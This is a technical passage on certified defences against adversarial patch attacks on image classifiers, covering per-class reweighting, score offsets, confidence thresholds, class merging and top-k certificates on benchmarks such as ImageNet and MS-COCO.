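$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

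Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, show why one might want this. Under attack, a network they trained against small changes to all pixels kept 71.9% accuracy on ships but only 21.2% on cats. Earlier methods use various rules of thumb to raise the weights of weak classes. The most extreme approach minimises $\max_k R_k$, which amounts to giving all the weight to the worst class at each moment.

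Class-optimal distribution training, the method that Zhi and colleagues propose, lies between equal weights and this extreme. It looks for the weights that make the total loss as large as possible, but they may move only a limited distance from the classes' ordinary shares. It then trains the network against those weights. The distance is the $\chi^2$-divergence, which for classes of equal size is $K\sum_k (w_k - 1/K)^2$. If this may be at most $\rho$, and $\rho$ is small enough to keep all weights positive, the largest possible total loss works out as

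$$\bar R + \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{sd}(R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average loss over the classes and $\mathrm{sd}(R)$ the standard deviation between them. Training then reduces the average and the spread together. Suppose four classes have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, and $\rho$ is 0.25. The weak class's weight rises from 25% to 47%, and each of the others falls to 18%.

Zhi and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones, but it can't separate classes that are indistinguishable in the images. Extra weight on "screen" would make the network label more monitors as screens, which helps one class at the expense of the other. If a class is weak because many of its labels are wrong, extra weight makes the network learn the wrong labels more thoroughly.

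### Penalising concentrated confusion

Jin and colleagues start from the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$ that the classifier labels $i$. The diagonal is set to zero, so each column adds up to the error of one class, and the largest column sum is the error of the weakest class. They bound this error by $\mu\lambda_{\max}(C)$, where $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C$, plus a term that depends on the network and the amount of training data. The factor $\mu$ is at most $\sqrt{K}$ and was close to 1 in their simulations with random matrices.

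Before each pass through the training data, the method computes the confusion matrix and the direction in which $\lambda_{\max}$ grows fastest. That direction is a matrix $G = uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are the left and right singular vectors that belong to the largest singular value of $C$. For each training picture in cell $(i,j)$ of the matrix, training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\nu),\,y\big) + G_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\nu) + \gamma(1-y)\,\big\|\,y\big).$$

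Here $f$ gives the network's confidences, $\nu$ is random noise, $y$ is 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere, $\gamma$ is a safety margin of 0.1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the confidences are from the right answer. Confusions that contribute most to $\lambda_{\max}$ thus get the largest penalty. (Taken literally, this $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is infinite as soon as any confidence goes to a wrong label. In practice one would use cross-entropy, which the paper also mentions.)

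The name is slightly misleading, because the largest eigenvalue and the largest singular value of an asymmetric matrix differ. If the network calls every screen a monitor and makes no other errors, the weakest class has an error of 100% and the largest singular value is 1, but the largest eigenvalue is 0. The bound with $\sqrt{K}$ holds for the singular value, which the algorithm also uses.

For ImageNet, $\sqrt{K}$ is about 32, so the difference between 1 and $\sqrt{K}$ matters. The singular value is 1 if the network always confuses a class with one lookalike, but 0.03 if it gets the class wrong just as often and spreads the errors evenly over the other 999 classes. The method should therefore focus on classes such as Appenzeller, which have a few lookalikes, and give little weight to classes of small objects whose wrong labels vary with the background.

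On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with this penalty for ten epochs raised the weakest class's certified accuracy and left the average nearly unchanged. In the best case, the weakest class rose from 26% to 38% and the average from 59.6% to 59.8%. The one earlier fairness method that Jin and colleagues tried in that setting reached 30% for the weakest class. In another setting, the weakest class rose from 32% to 42%, while four earlier methods reached 32% to 36%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the weakest class rose from 12% to 18% for the smallest change tested and from 2% to 4% for a larger one.

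These gains involve few pictures, since 26% and 38% are 13 and 19 pictures out of 50. Nearly every setting shows a gain, but the settings share test pictures, so they are not independent. On Tiny-ImageNet, Jin and colleagues picked the class that was weakest in the original network and measured it again after fine-tuning, by which point another class may have become the weakest.

### How to test these methods on patches

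Zhi and colleagues and Jin and colleagues built their methods for changes spread over the whole picture. Adapting them to double masking mainly means replacing the loss. The natural choice for class $k$ is the average loss under the worst pair of masks,

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[\max_{m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}} -\log p_k(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1)\Big],$$

which the greedy search can approximate. For the confusion matrix, each picture that fails the certificate check would count under the wrong label that it receives from its worst pair. Each column would then add up to the share of that class's pictures without a certificate.

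An experiment on ImageNet could compare the same network trained in four ways: with random Cutout, Greedy Cutout, Greedy Cutout with class-optimal weights, and Greedy Cutout with the penalty on confusion. Comparing the last two with plain Greedy Cutout matters most, because it would show what focusing on weak classes adds to better occlusion training. All versions should train for the same number of epochs, each with at least five random seeds.

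The experiment would use half of the validation pictures to find the 50 classes with the lowest certified accuracy under Greedy Cutout, then test all four versions on the 1,250 pictures of those classes in the other half. At a certified accuracy of about 20%, the margin of error is roughly 2 points, small enough to detect a gain of 5 points. The experiment should also use the first half to find the lowest 50 classes separately for each version, to catch cases where the weakness has only moved to other classes.

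For each class, the results should include clean accuracy, the certification rate and the most frequent wrong labels. If Appenzeller gains certificates and the Greater Swiss Mountain dog loses as many, the training has only shifted the boundary between them. A real improvement would raise the combined certified accuracy of the four Swiss mountain dogs. The analysis is also worth repeating without the pictures that annotators have found to be mislabeled, since training can't be expected to fix those errors.

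## Class-specific thresholds and changes to the label set

Instead of retraining the network to change its scores on masked pictures, a defender can change how the defence turns those scores into an answer. Voting defences compare vote counts, and Levine and Feizi's version also requires a label to reach a minimum score on a strip before the strip can vote for it. Double masking has no threshold of its own, but its base classifier picks the label with the highest score, so adding a constant to one class's score works much like a threshold. Some detection defences use a confidence threshold to decide when to raise an alarm, and a classifier that can name several objects needs one to decide whether each object is present.

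The proof remains valid if any of these numbers are set separately for each class, as long as the patch can't influence them. In practice, the defender has to fix them before seeing the image.

### A bonus in votes

Suppose the defender gives each class $c$ a fixed bonus $b_c$ and returns the label with the largest total $n_c + b_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of votes. If a patch can touch at most $\Delta$ strips, the certificate requires

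$$n_y + b_y > \max_{c \neq y}\,(n_c + b_c) + 2\Delta .$$

A patch can shrink the true class's lead by at most $2\Delta$ votes and cannot change the bonuses, so a true class $y$ that meets the condition keeps the largest total. Levine and Feizi's tie-breaking rule already acts like a bonus of less than one vote for classes early in the list.

The following invented example uses 224 strips and a 32-pixel patch, for which $2\Delta$ is 100. It has 50 pictures each of Appenzellers and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, and other breeds get too few votes to matter.

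| Lead of the right breed over the other | Appenzeller pictures | Greater Swiss Mountain dog pictures |
|---|---|---|
| −10 or lower | 12 | 5 |
| −9 to 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 to 90 | 20 | 18 |
| 91 to 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101 to 110 | 2 | 6 |
| 111 or higher | 3 | 11 |

Without a bonus, a certificate requires a lead of at least 101 votes, which 5 Appenzellers and 17 Greater Swiss Mountain dogs have. A bonus of 10 votes for Appenzeller lowers the required lead to 91 for Appenzellers and raises it to 111 for Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. The number of certificates then rises to 10 for Appenzellers, which increases their certified accuracy from 10% to 20%, and falls to 11 for Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, so the two classes together lose one certificate. Without an attack, the number of correct labels rises from 34 to 38 for Appenzellers and falls from 43 to 40 for Greater Swiss Mountain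 dogs.

The bonus also counts against the other 998 classes. Without the bonus, an image of a bus with 105 votes for the correct class and at most 4 for any other would be certified. With it, Appenzeller has a total of 10 even if no strip votes for it, and the bus's lead of 95 is too small for a certificate. A bonus of 325 would give Appenzeller a certified accuracy of 100% and every other class zero, because the classifier would label every image Appenzeller. A gain for one class is therefore hard to interpret without the results for the others.

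The minimum score for a strip's vote can also differ between classes, because a strip that the patch touches still changes each class's count by at most one. Lowering the minimum for Appenzeller adds votes only from strips that show some sign of the breed, so it should harm results for buses less than a bonus would.

### Offsets in double masking

For double masking, the defender can add a fixed offset $o_c$ to the base classifier's score $s_c$ for each class:

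$$F_o(x) = \arg\max_c\, \big[\, s_c(x) + o_c \,\big].$$

The theorem holds for any classifier, including $F_o$. An offset changes the constant that the last layer of a typical network already adds to each class's score. An offset of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds the network gives a class against any other class. As with retraining, the defender has to repeat the certificate check with the offsets in place.

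Offsets can certify pictures from both of two competing classes, but only under a condition. Take a picture of class $a$ and a picture of class $b$, with all other classes far behind. Let $\ell_a$ be the smallest lead that $a$ has over $b$ in the first picture under any pair of masks, and $\ell_b$ the smallest lead that $b$ has over $a$ in the second. An offset $d$ in favour of $a$ certifies the first picture if $\ell_a + d > 0$ and the second if $\ell_b - d > 0$. Some value of $d$ satisfies both exactly when

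$$\ell_a + \ell_b > 0 .$$

If an Appenzeller's smallest lead is −0.2 and a Greater Swiss Mountain dog's is 0.5, adding any offset between 0.2 and 0.5 to the Appenzeller score certifies both. The offset corrects the network's bias towards the Greater Swiss Mountain dog.

No offset can do this for a 30 sign and an 80 sign that look identical under some pair of masks. "80" trails in one masked picture by as much as "30" leads in the other, so $\ell_a + \ell_b$ can't be positive. The offset only determines which of the two signs can have a certificate.

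Offsets should also do little for small objects. When the masks hide the whole object, the true class would need an offset large enough to raise its score above those of sinks, trays and whatever else is in view. The classifier would then mislabel many images of those other classes that it now labels correctly. Offsets are better suited to a class whose score is close to that of only one other class.

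### Offsets that depend on the picture

Choosing the offset based on the unmasked picture breaks the proof, for example by adding 0.5 to the score for Appenzeller whenever that picture seems to show a dog on a mountain pasture. The proof relies on the clean and patched pictures getting the same label once a mask covers the patch. If the offset comes from the unmasked picture, a patch can change the offset, and the label may differ even though the masked pictures are identical.

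Suppose the correct label for an image, Greater Swiss Mountain dog, leads Appenzeller by 0.1 to 0.4 under every pair of masks, and the image is certified when no offsets are used. An attacker adds a patch that makes the whole picture trigger the rule, which raises Appenzeller's score by 0.5 under every pair of masks. Appenzeller now wins even under the masks that hide the patch. The attacker controls the predictions under the masks that leave the patch visible. If those are also "Appenzeller", all the labels agree and double masking returns the wrong breed.

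The rule is safe if the defence applies it separately to each masked picture, using only what is visible there, because the offset is then part of the base classifier. Offsets can also depend on information from outside the picture. For example, a car could use its position on a map to choose different offsets for traffic signs in towns and on motorways, though each set needs its own certificates. Recomputing the offsets from recent camera pictures would be risky, because some may contain patches.

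### Choosing offsets on held-out pictures

An image's certificate is valid no matter how the defender chose the offsets, but the measured share of certified images will be too high unless the defender tunes and tests the offsets on separate sets of images.

With 1,000 classes, ImageNet has 999 offsets to choose, since only the differences between offsets matter. Half of the validation set provides 25 images per class. For a class with a true certified accuracy of 20%, an estimate from 25 images has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a search over many offsets will mostly fit noise. It seems safer to tune only the classes whose images usually fail certification because of one particular other class, and to leave the other offsets at zero.

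The search takes little compute because the defender runs the network only once on every masked tuning picture and stores the scores. These take up about 33 gigabytes for half of the validation set at two bytes per score. The defender can then try any set of offsets without running the network again. Choosing what to maximise is harder. Maximising average certified accuracy may sacrifice a weak class, while maximising the worst class may lose hundreds of certificates in other classes. A compromise is again to maximise the average of the lowest 5% of classes, with a limit on how far overall clean accuracy may fall.

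### Confidence thresholds in certified detection

Certified detection usually requires the true label under every single mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, published in December 2025, proposes a method called HiCert that tolerates wrong labels if the network is unsure of them. With a confidence threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, it has two rules:

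- A clean picture gets a certificate if every wrong label under a mask has a confidence below $\tau$.
- An incoming picture raises an alarm if some masked version gets a different label from the whole picture, or gets the same label with a confidence below $\tau$.

To prove this, suppose a patch causes a certified picture to be mislabeled, and consider a mask that covers the patch. If the masked version has a different label from the patched picture, the disagreement raises the alarm. If it has the same wrong label, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below $\tau$, which also raises the alarm.

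The results below are for ImageNet with a 2% patch and a base classifier with 82.5% clean accuracy. A threshold of zero gives the older rule.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Certified accuracy | Certified, and no alarm on the clean picture | Alarms on correctly labelled clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 30.9% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 37.6% |
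| 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

Certified accuracy increases with the threshold, but it includes images that trigger an alarm even without a patch. The share of images that are both certified and usable without further checks falls from 69.3% to 42.4% at a threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 1, the method raises an alarm on every image and therefore certifies them all.

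The additional certificates protect against real attacks. In the same paper, a patch attack got past the older rule on more than a quarter of the ImageNet pictures tested, at all three patch sizes. With HiCert, the share was below a fifth in every setting.

The HiCert experiments use one threshold for all classes. The proof would still hold with a separate threshold $\tau_c$ for each label $c$, applied whenever a masked picture gets that label. In the critical case, the masked version and the patched picture have the same wrong label, so the certificate and the alarm use the same threshold. The paper doesn't test this extension, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

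Raising the threshold for one class helps to certify images of other classes. The paper describes a traffic sign for 50 km/h that some masks turn into a 100. Suppose those wrong labels have confidences of up to 0.7. Raising the threshold for the label "100" to 0.75 would allow the 50 sign to be certified, but genuine 100 signs would then raise an alarm whenever a masked version had a confidence below 0.75. A defender could accept these alarms and leave the threshold for "50" low, because mistaking a 50 for a 100 is more dangerous than the reverse.

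PatchGuard++, an earlier detection defence, certifies a picture only if every masked version is classified correctly with confidence above $\tau$, and it ignores disagreements from less confident predictions. At a threshold of 0.8 it certifies only 42.4% of the pictures, but fewer than 1% of correctly classified clean pictures raise an alarm. Class-specific thresholds would also be valid for this defence. Lowering the threshold for "50" would certify more 50 signs, but it would also cause more false alarms on other signs that look like a 50 under some mask.

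HiCert fails to certify some pictures even at a threshold of 0.9. Inspection showed that many of these contain objects from two classes. No threshold handles such pictures well, because hiding one object makes the network confidently predict the other's class.

### A separate decision for each label

A multi-label classifier can name several objects in one image, because it scores every class from 0 to 1 and reports each class whose score exceeds a threshold. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats such a classifier as a collection of yes-or-no classifiers, one per class, and applies double masking to each separately.

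A separate threshold $t_c$ for each class $c$ fits easily into this design. The presence of class $c$ is certified when its lowest score under any pair of masks is above $t_c$, and its absence is certified when its highest score is at or below $t_c$. Raising the threshold for spoons therefore makes it easier to certify that spoons are absent but harder to certify that they are present. It has no effect on the certificates for forks, whereas offsets in a single-label classifier always shift certificates between competing classes.

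Jacob and colleagues measure this trade-off with certified recall and certified precision. Certified recall is the share of objects present that the defence provably finds. Certified precision is the number of objects provably found, divided by that number plus the number of absent objects that the defence can't provably rule out. Suppose 10 pictures contain a spoon and 90 don't. With a threshold of 0.5, the defence certifies 3 of the spoons and rules out a spoon in 88 of the other pictures. Certified recall is 30% and certified precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. With a threshold of 0.3, the defence might certify 7 spoons but rule out a spoon in only 78 of the other pictures. Certified recall would then be 70% and certified precision 7 out of 19, or 37%.

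Certified precision can fall steeply as certified recall rises. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, the best certified precision against a 2% patch was about 96% at a certified recall of 25%, 56% at 50% and 26% at 75%. These figures assume that a single patch can be in only one place. If a patch can hide the cat only when placed on the left and the dog only when placed on the right, an attacker can't remove both, so the calculation uses the one position that threatens the most labels.

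The supplement to *PatchDEMUX* lists the thresholds behind these curves, from 0 up to 0.99999. Each value appears to apply to all 80 classes, and the tables give no results for individual classes. A pooled recall of 50% could therefore include a recall of 80% for cats and 10% for spoons. Separate thresholds for each class could narrow this gap, with some loss of precision for spoons. They can't help when the masks hide a spoon completely.

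Moving ImageNet to this multi-label design would let a network report both "screen" and "monitor" without either counting as an error. The training labels would have to list every object in a picture, which the original ImageNet labels do not. The defense would also be slow. Classifying an MS-COCO picture takes 5.7 seconds with 36 masks, compared with 31 milliseconds for the undefended network, because at least one of the 80 classes usually needs the second round of masking.

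### Merging similar classes

The defender can also merge screens and monitors into one class by mapping each of the base classifier's labels to a group. A picture is then certified if the classifier outputs a label from the correct group under every pair of masks. Any picture certified for its original label stays certified, and pictures from classes outside the merged group are unaffected.

The merging has to happen before double masking. Suppose that, with the patch covered, the classifier labels an Appenzeller as "Appenzeller" under some second masks and "Greater Swiss Mountain dog" under others. If the labels are separate, these predictions disagree, so double masking rejects the mask that covers the patch. It can then return "cat" if the attacker has made that the majority label, and merging the dog breeds afterwards won't correct the error. If the breeds are merged first, the predictions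 agree and double masking returns the right group.

Merging helps voting defences too. The Appenzeller picture that lacked a certificate at 120 votes to 80 would have 200 votes for the merged class, which is more than enough of a lead. But with voting, merging can also take certificates away from other classes. A hamster picture with 130 votes for the correct class has a certificate if two dog breeds get 25 votes each and no other class gets more. Merging the two breeds gives them 50 votes together and cuts the hamster's lead from 105 to 80, below the 100 it needs.

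Certified accuracy always rises or stays the same when a defender merges classes for double masking, and it would reach 100% if all 1,000 classes became one. The increase is useful only if the lost distinction doesn't matter. Merging screen and monitor loses nothing of value. Whether the four Swiss mountain dogs should stay separate depends on the user, but merging them gains little because they make up only 0.4% of ImageNet's validation images. Merging speed limit signs into one class would remove the speed itself, which drivers need to know.

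The defence can still give the specific label without a guarantee. It could return "Swiss mountain dog, probably an Appenzeller", where the certificate covers the group and the breed is only a best guess. This keeps most of the information for unattacked pictures, as long as users understand that an attacker can change the breed.

### Certifying the top k answers

A top-k certificate guarantees that the true label is among the first $k$ answers, so the set of acceptable labels can differ between pictures. Zhou, Wang and colleagues developed CostCert, a top-k certificate for voting defences. It starts from the votes that a patch at a given position can't change. It then adds up how many votes the attacker would need to bring enough rival labels at least level with the true label to push it out of the top $k$.

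Let $u_c$ be the number of untouched votes for class $c$, and suppose that $n$ classes, including the true class $y$, have at least $u_y$ of them. If $n$ is at most $k$, the attacker still has to lift $k-n+1$ other classes, and the cheapest choice is the set $E$ of classes closest behind. The picture has a top-k certificate if

$$\sum_{c \in E} (u_y - u_c) > \Delta$$

for every patch position. For $k = 1$, this is the improved vote condition of Metzen and Yatsura.

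Suppose the patch touches 50 strips, and the votes from the untouched strips are 60 for Appenzeller, 35 for Greater Swiss Mountain dog and 30 for Bernese mountain dog, with every other class below 30. The attacker needs only 25 votes to bring the first rival level with Appenzeller, so there is no ordinary certificate. Pushing Appenzeller out of the top two would mean raising both rivals, which takes 25 + 30 = 55 votes, more than the 50 available. Earlier methods compared the true class with each rival separately, which in effect let the attacker give the same 50 votes to both.

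The results for ImageNet with a 2% patch and 19-pixel strips are:

| Answers allowed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 66.4% |

Allowing a second answer adds the most, almost 12 points. With the same votes, the earlier counting method certifies only 52.1% for five answers, so more than half of the gain from one answer to five comes from the better proof. CostCert also removes the cut-off that ordinary voting certificates reach at a patch width of 96 pixels. For 2,365 ImageNet pictures, all 224 strips vote for the right class. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 strips, and the remaining 110 votes are too few to guarantee first place. But pushing the true label out of the top two would take 220 votes, more than the 114 the patch can change.

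Zhou, Wang and colleagues report no results by class. Classes with a few close lookalikes should gain the most, provided that $k$ is large enough to include them. For example, an Appenzeller may need $k = 4$ if three other breeds look like it. Small objects should gain less. If an object is 45 pixels wide, 63 strips show it, and a patch can touch 50 of them. The remaining 13 votes may not be enough to put the correct class in the top five, because the background strips vote as well.

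The researchers state that double masking can't provide top-k certificates, since its proof needs all predictions to agree on one label. The theorem in *PatchDEMUX* suggests a partial way around this. If a yes-or-no classifier for each class predicts whether that class is among the base classifier's top five, double masking can guarantee that the true label appears in the returned list, but not that the list has only five entries under attack. This is an inference from the theorem, and tests would be needed to show how long the lists become.

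Guaranteeing that the correct class is in the list is useful when a person reads the list, as in an app that identifies products or medicinal herbs from photographs. The attacker can still decide which class comes first, and it might be a counterfeit product or a poisonous plant. For a car, a list of speed limits containing 30, 50 and 80 is hardly more useful than a merged class.

### Sending weak classes to a person

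If a class stays weak, a defender might send its pictures to a human reviewer. Selecting pictures that the defended classifier assigns to the weak class would miss successful attacks on that class, because the patch changes the label. For example, if a patch turns a 30 sign into an 80, reviewing every sign labelled "30" would catch other signs mislabelled as 30 but miss the attacked one. Reviewing signs labelled "80" as well wouldn't be enough either, since an attacker may be able to produce some third label.

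Sending every alarm from a detection defence to the reviewer avoids this problem, because an attack on a certified picture raises the alarm whatever wrong label the attacker chooses. But the reviewer then has many false alarms to check. In the HiCert results, about 24% of all unattacked ImageNet pictures raise an alarm under the older rule and about 57% at a threshold of 0.8. Raising the threshold only for the labels that weak classes are mistaken for should require far fewer reviews. The HiCert paper also suggests photographing an object several times in quick succession, because very similar pictures often differ in whether they raise a false alarm.

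Merging classes allows a more targeted rule for review. If double masking certifies that a sign is some kind of speed limit, the classifier will label every patched version "speed limit", so a rule that sends this group for review will always catch it. In the test by Saxena and colleagues, this rule would have sent about a third of all signs for review. The reviewer also has to be able to recognise what the classifier could not. A person can often recognise a small object next to a sticker, but few people can tell an Appenzeller from a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, and nobody can read a digit that the sticker covers. A moving car has no time to ask a person, so it would have to get the number from a map or another picture of the sign.
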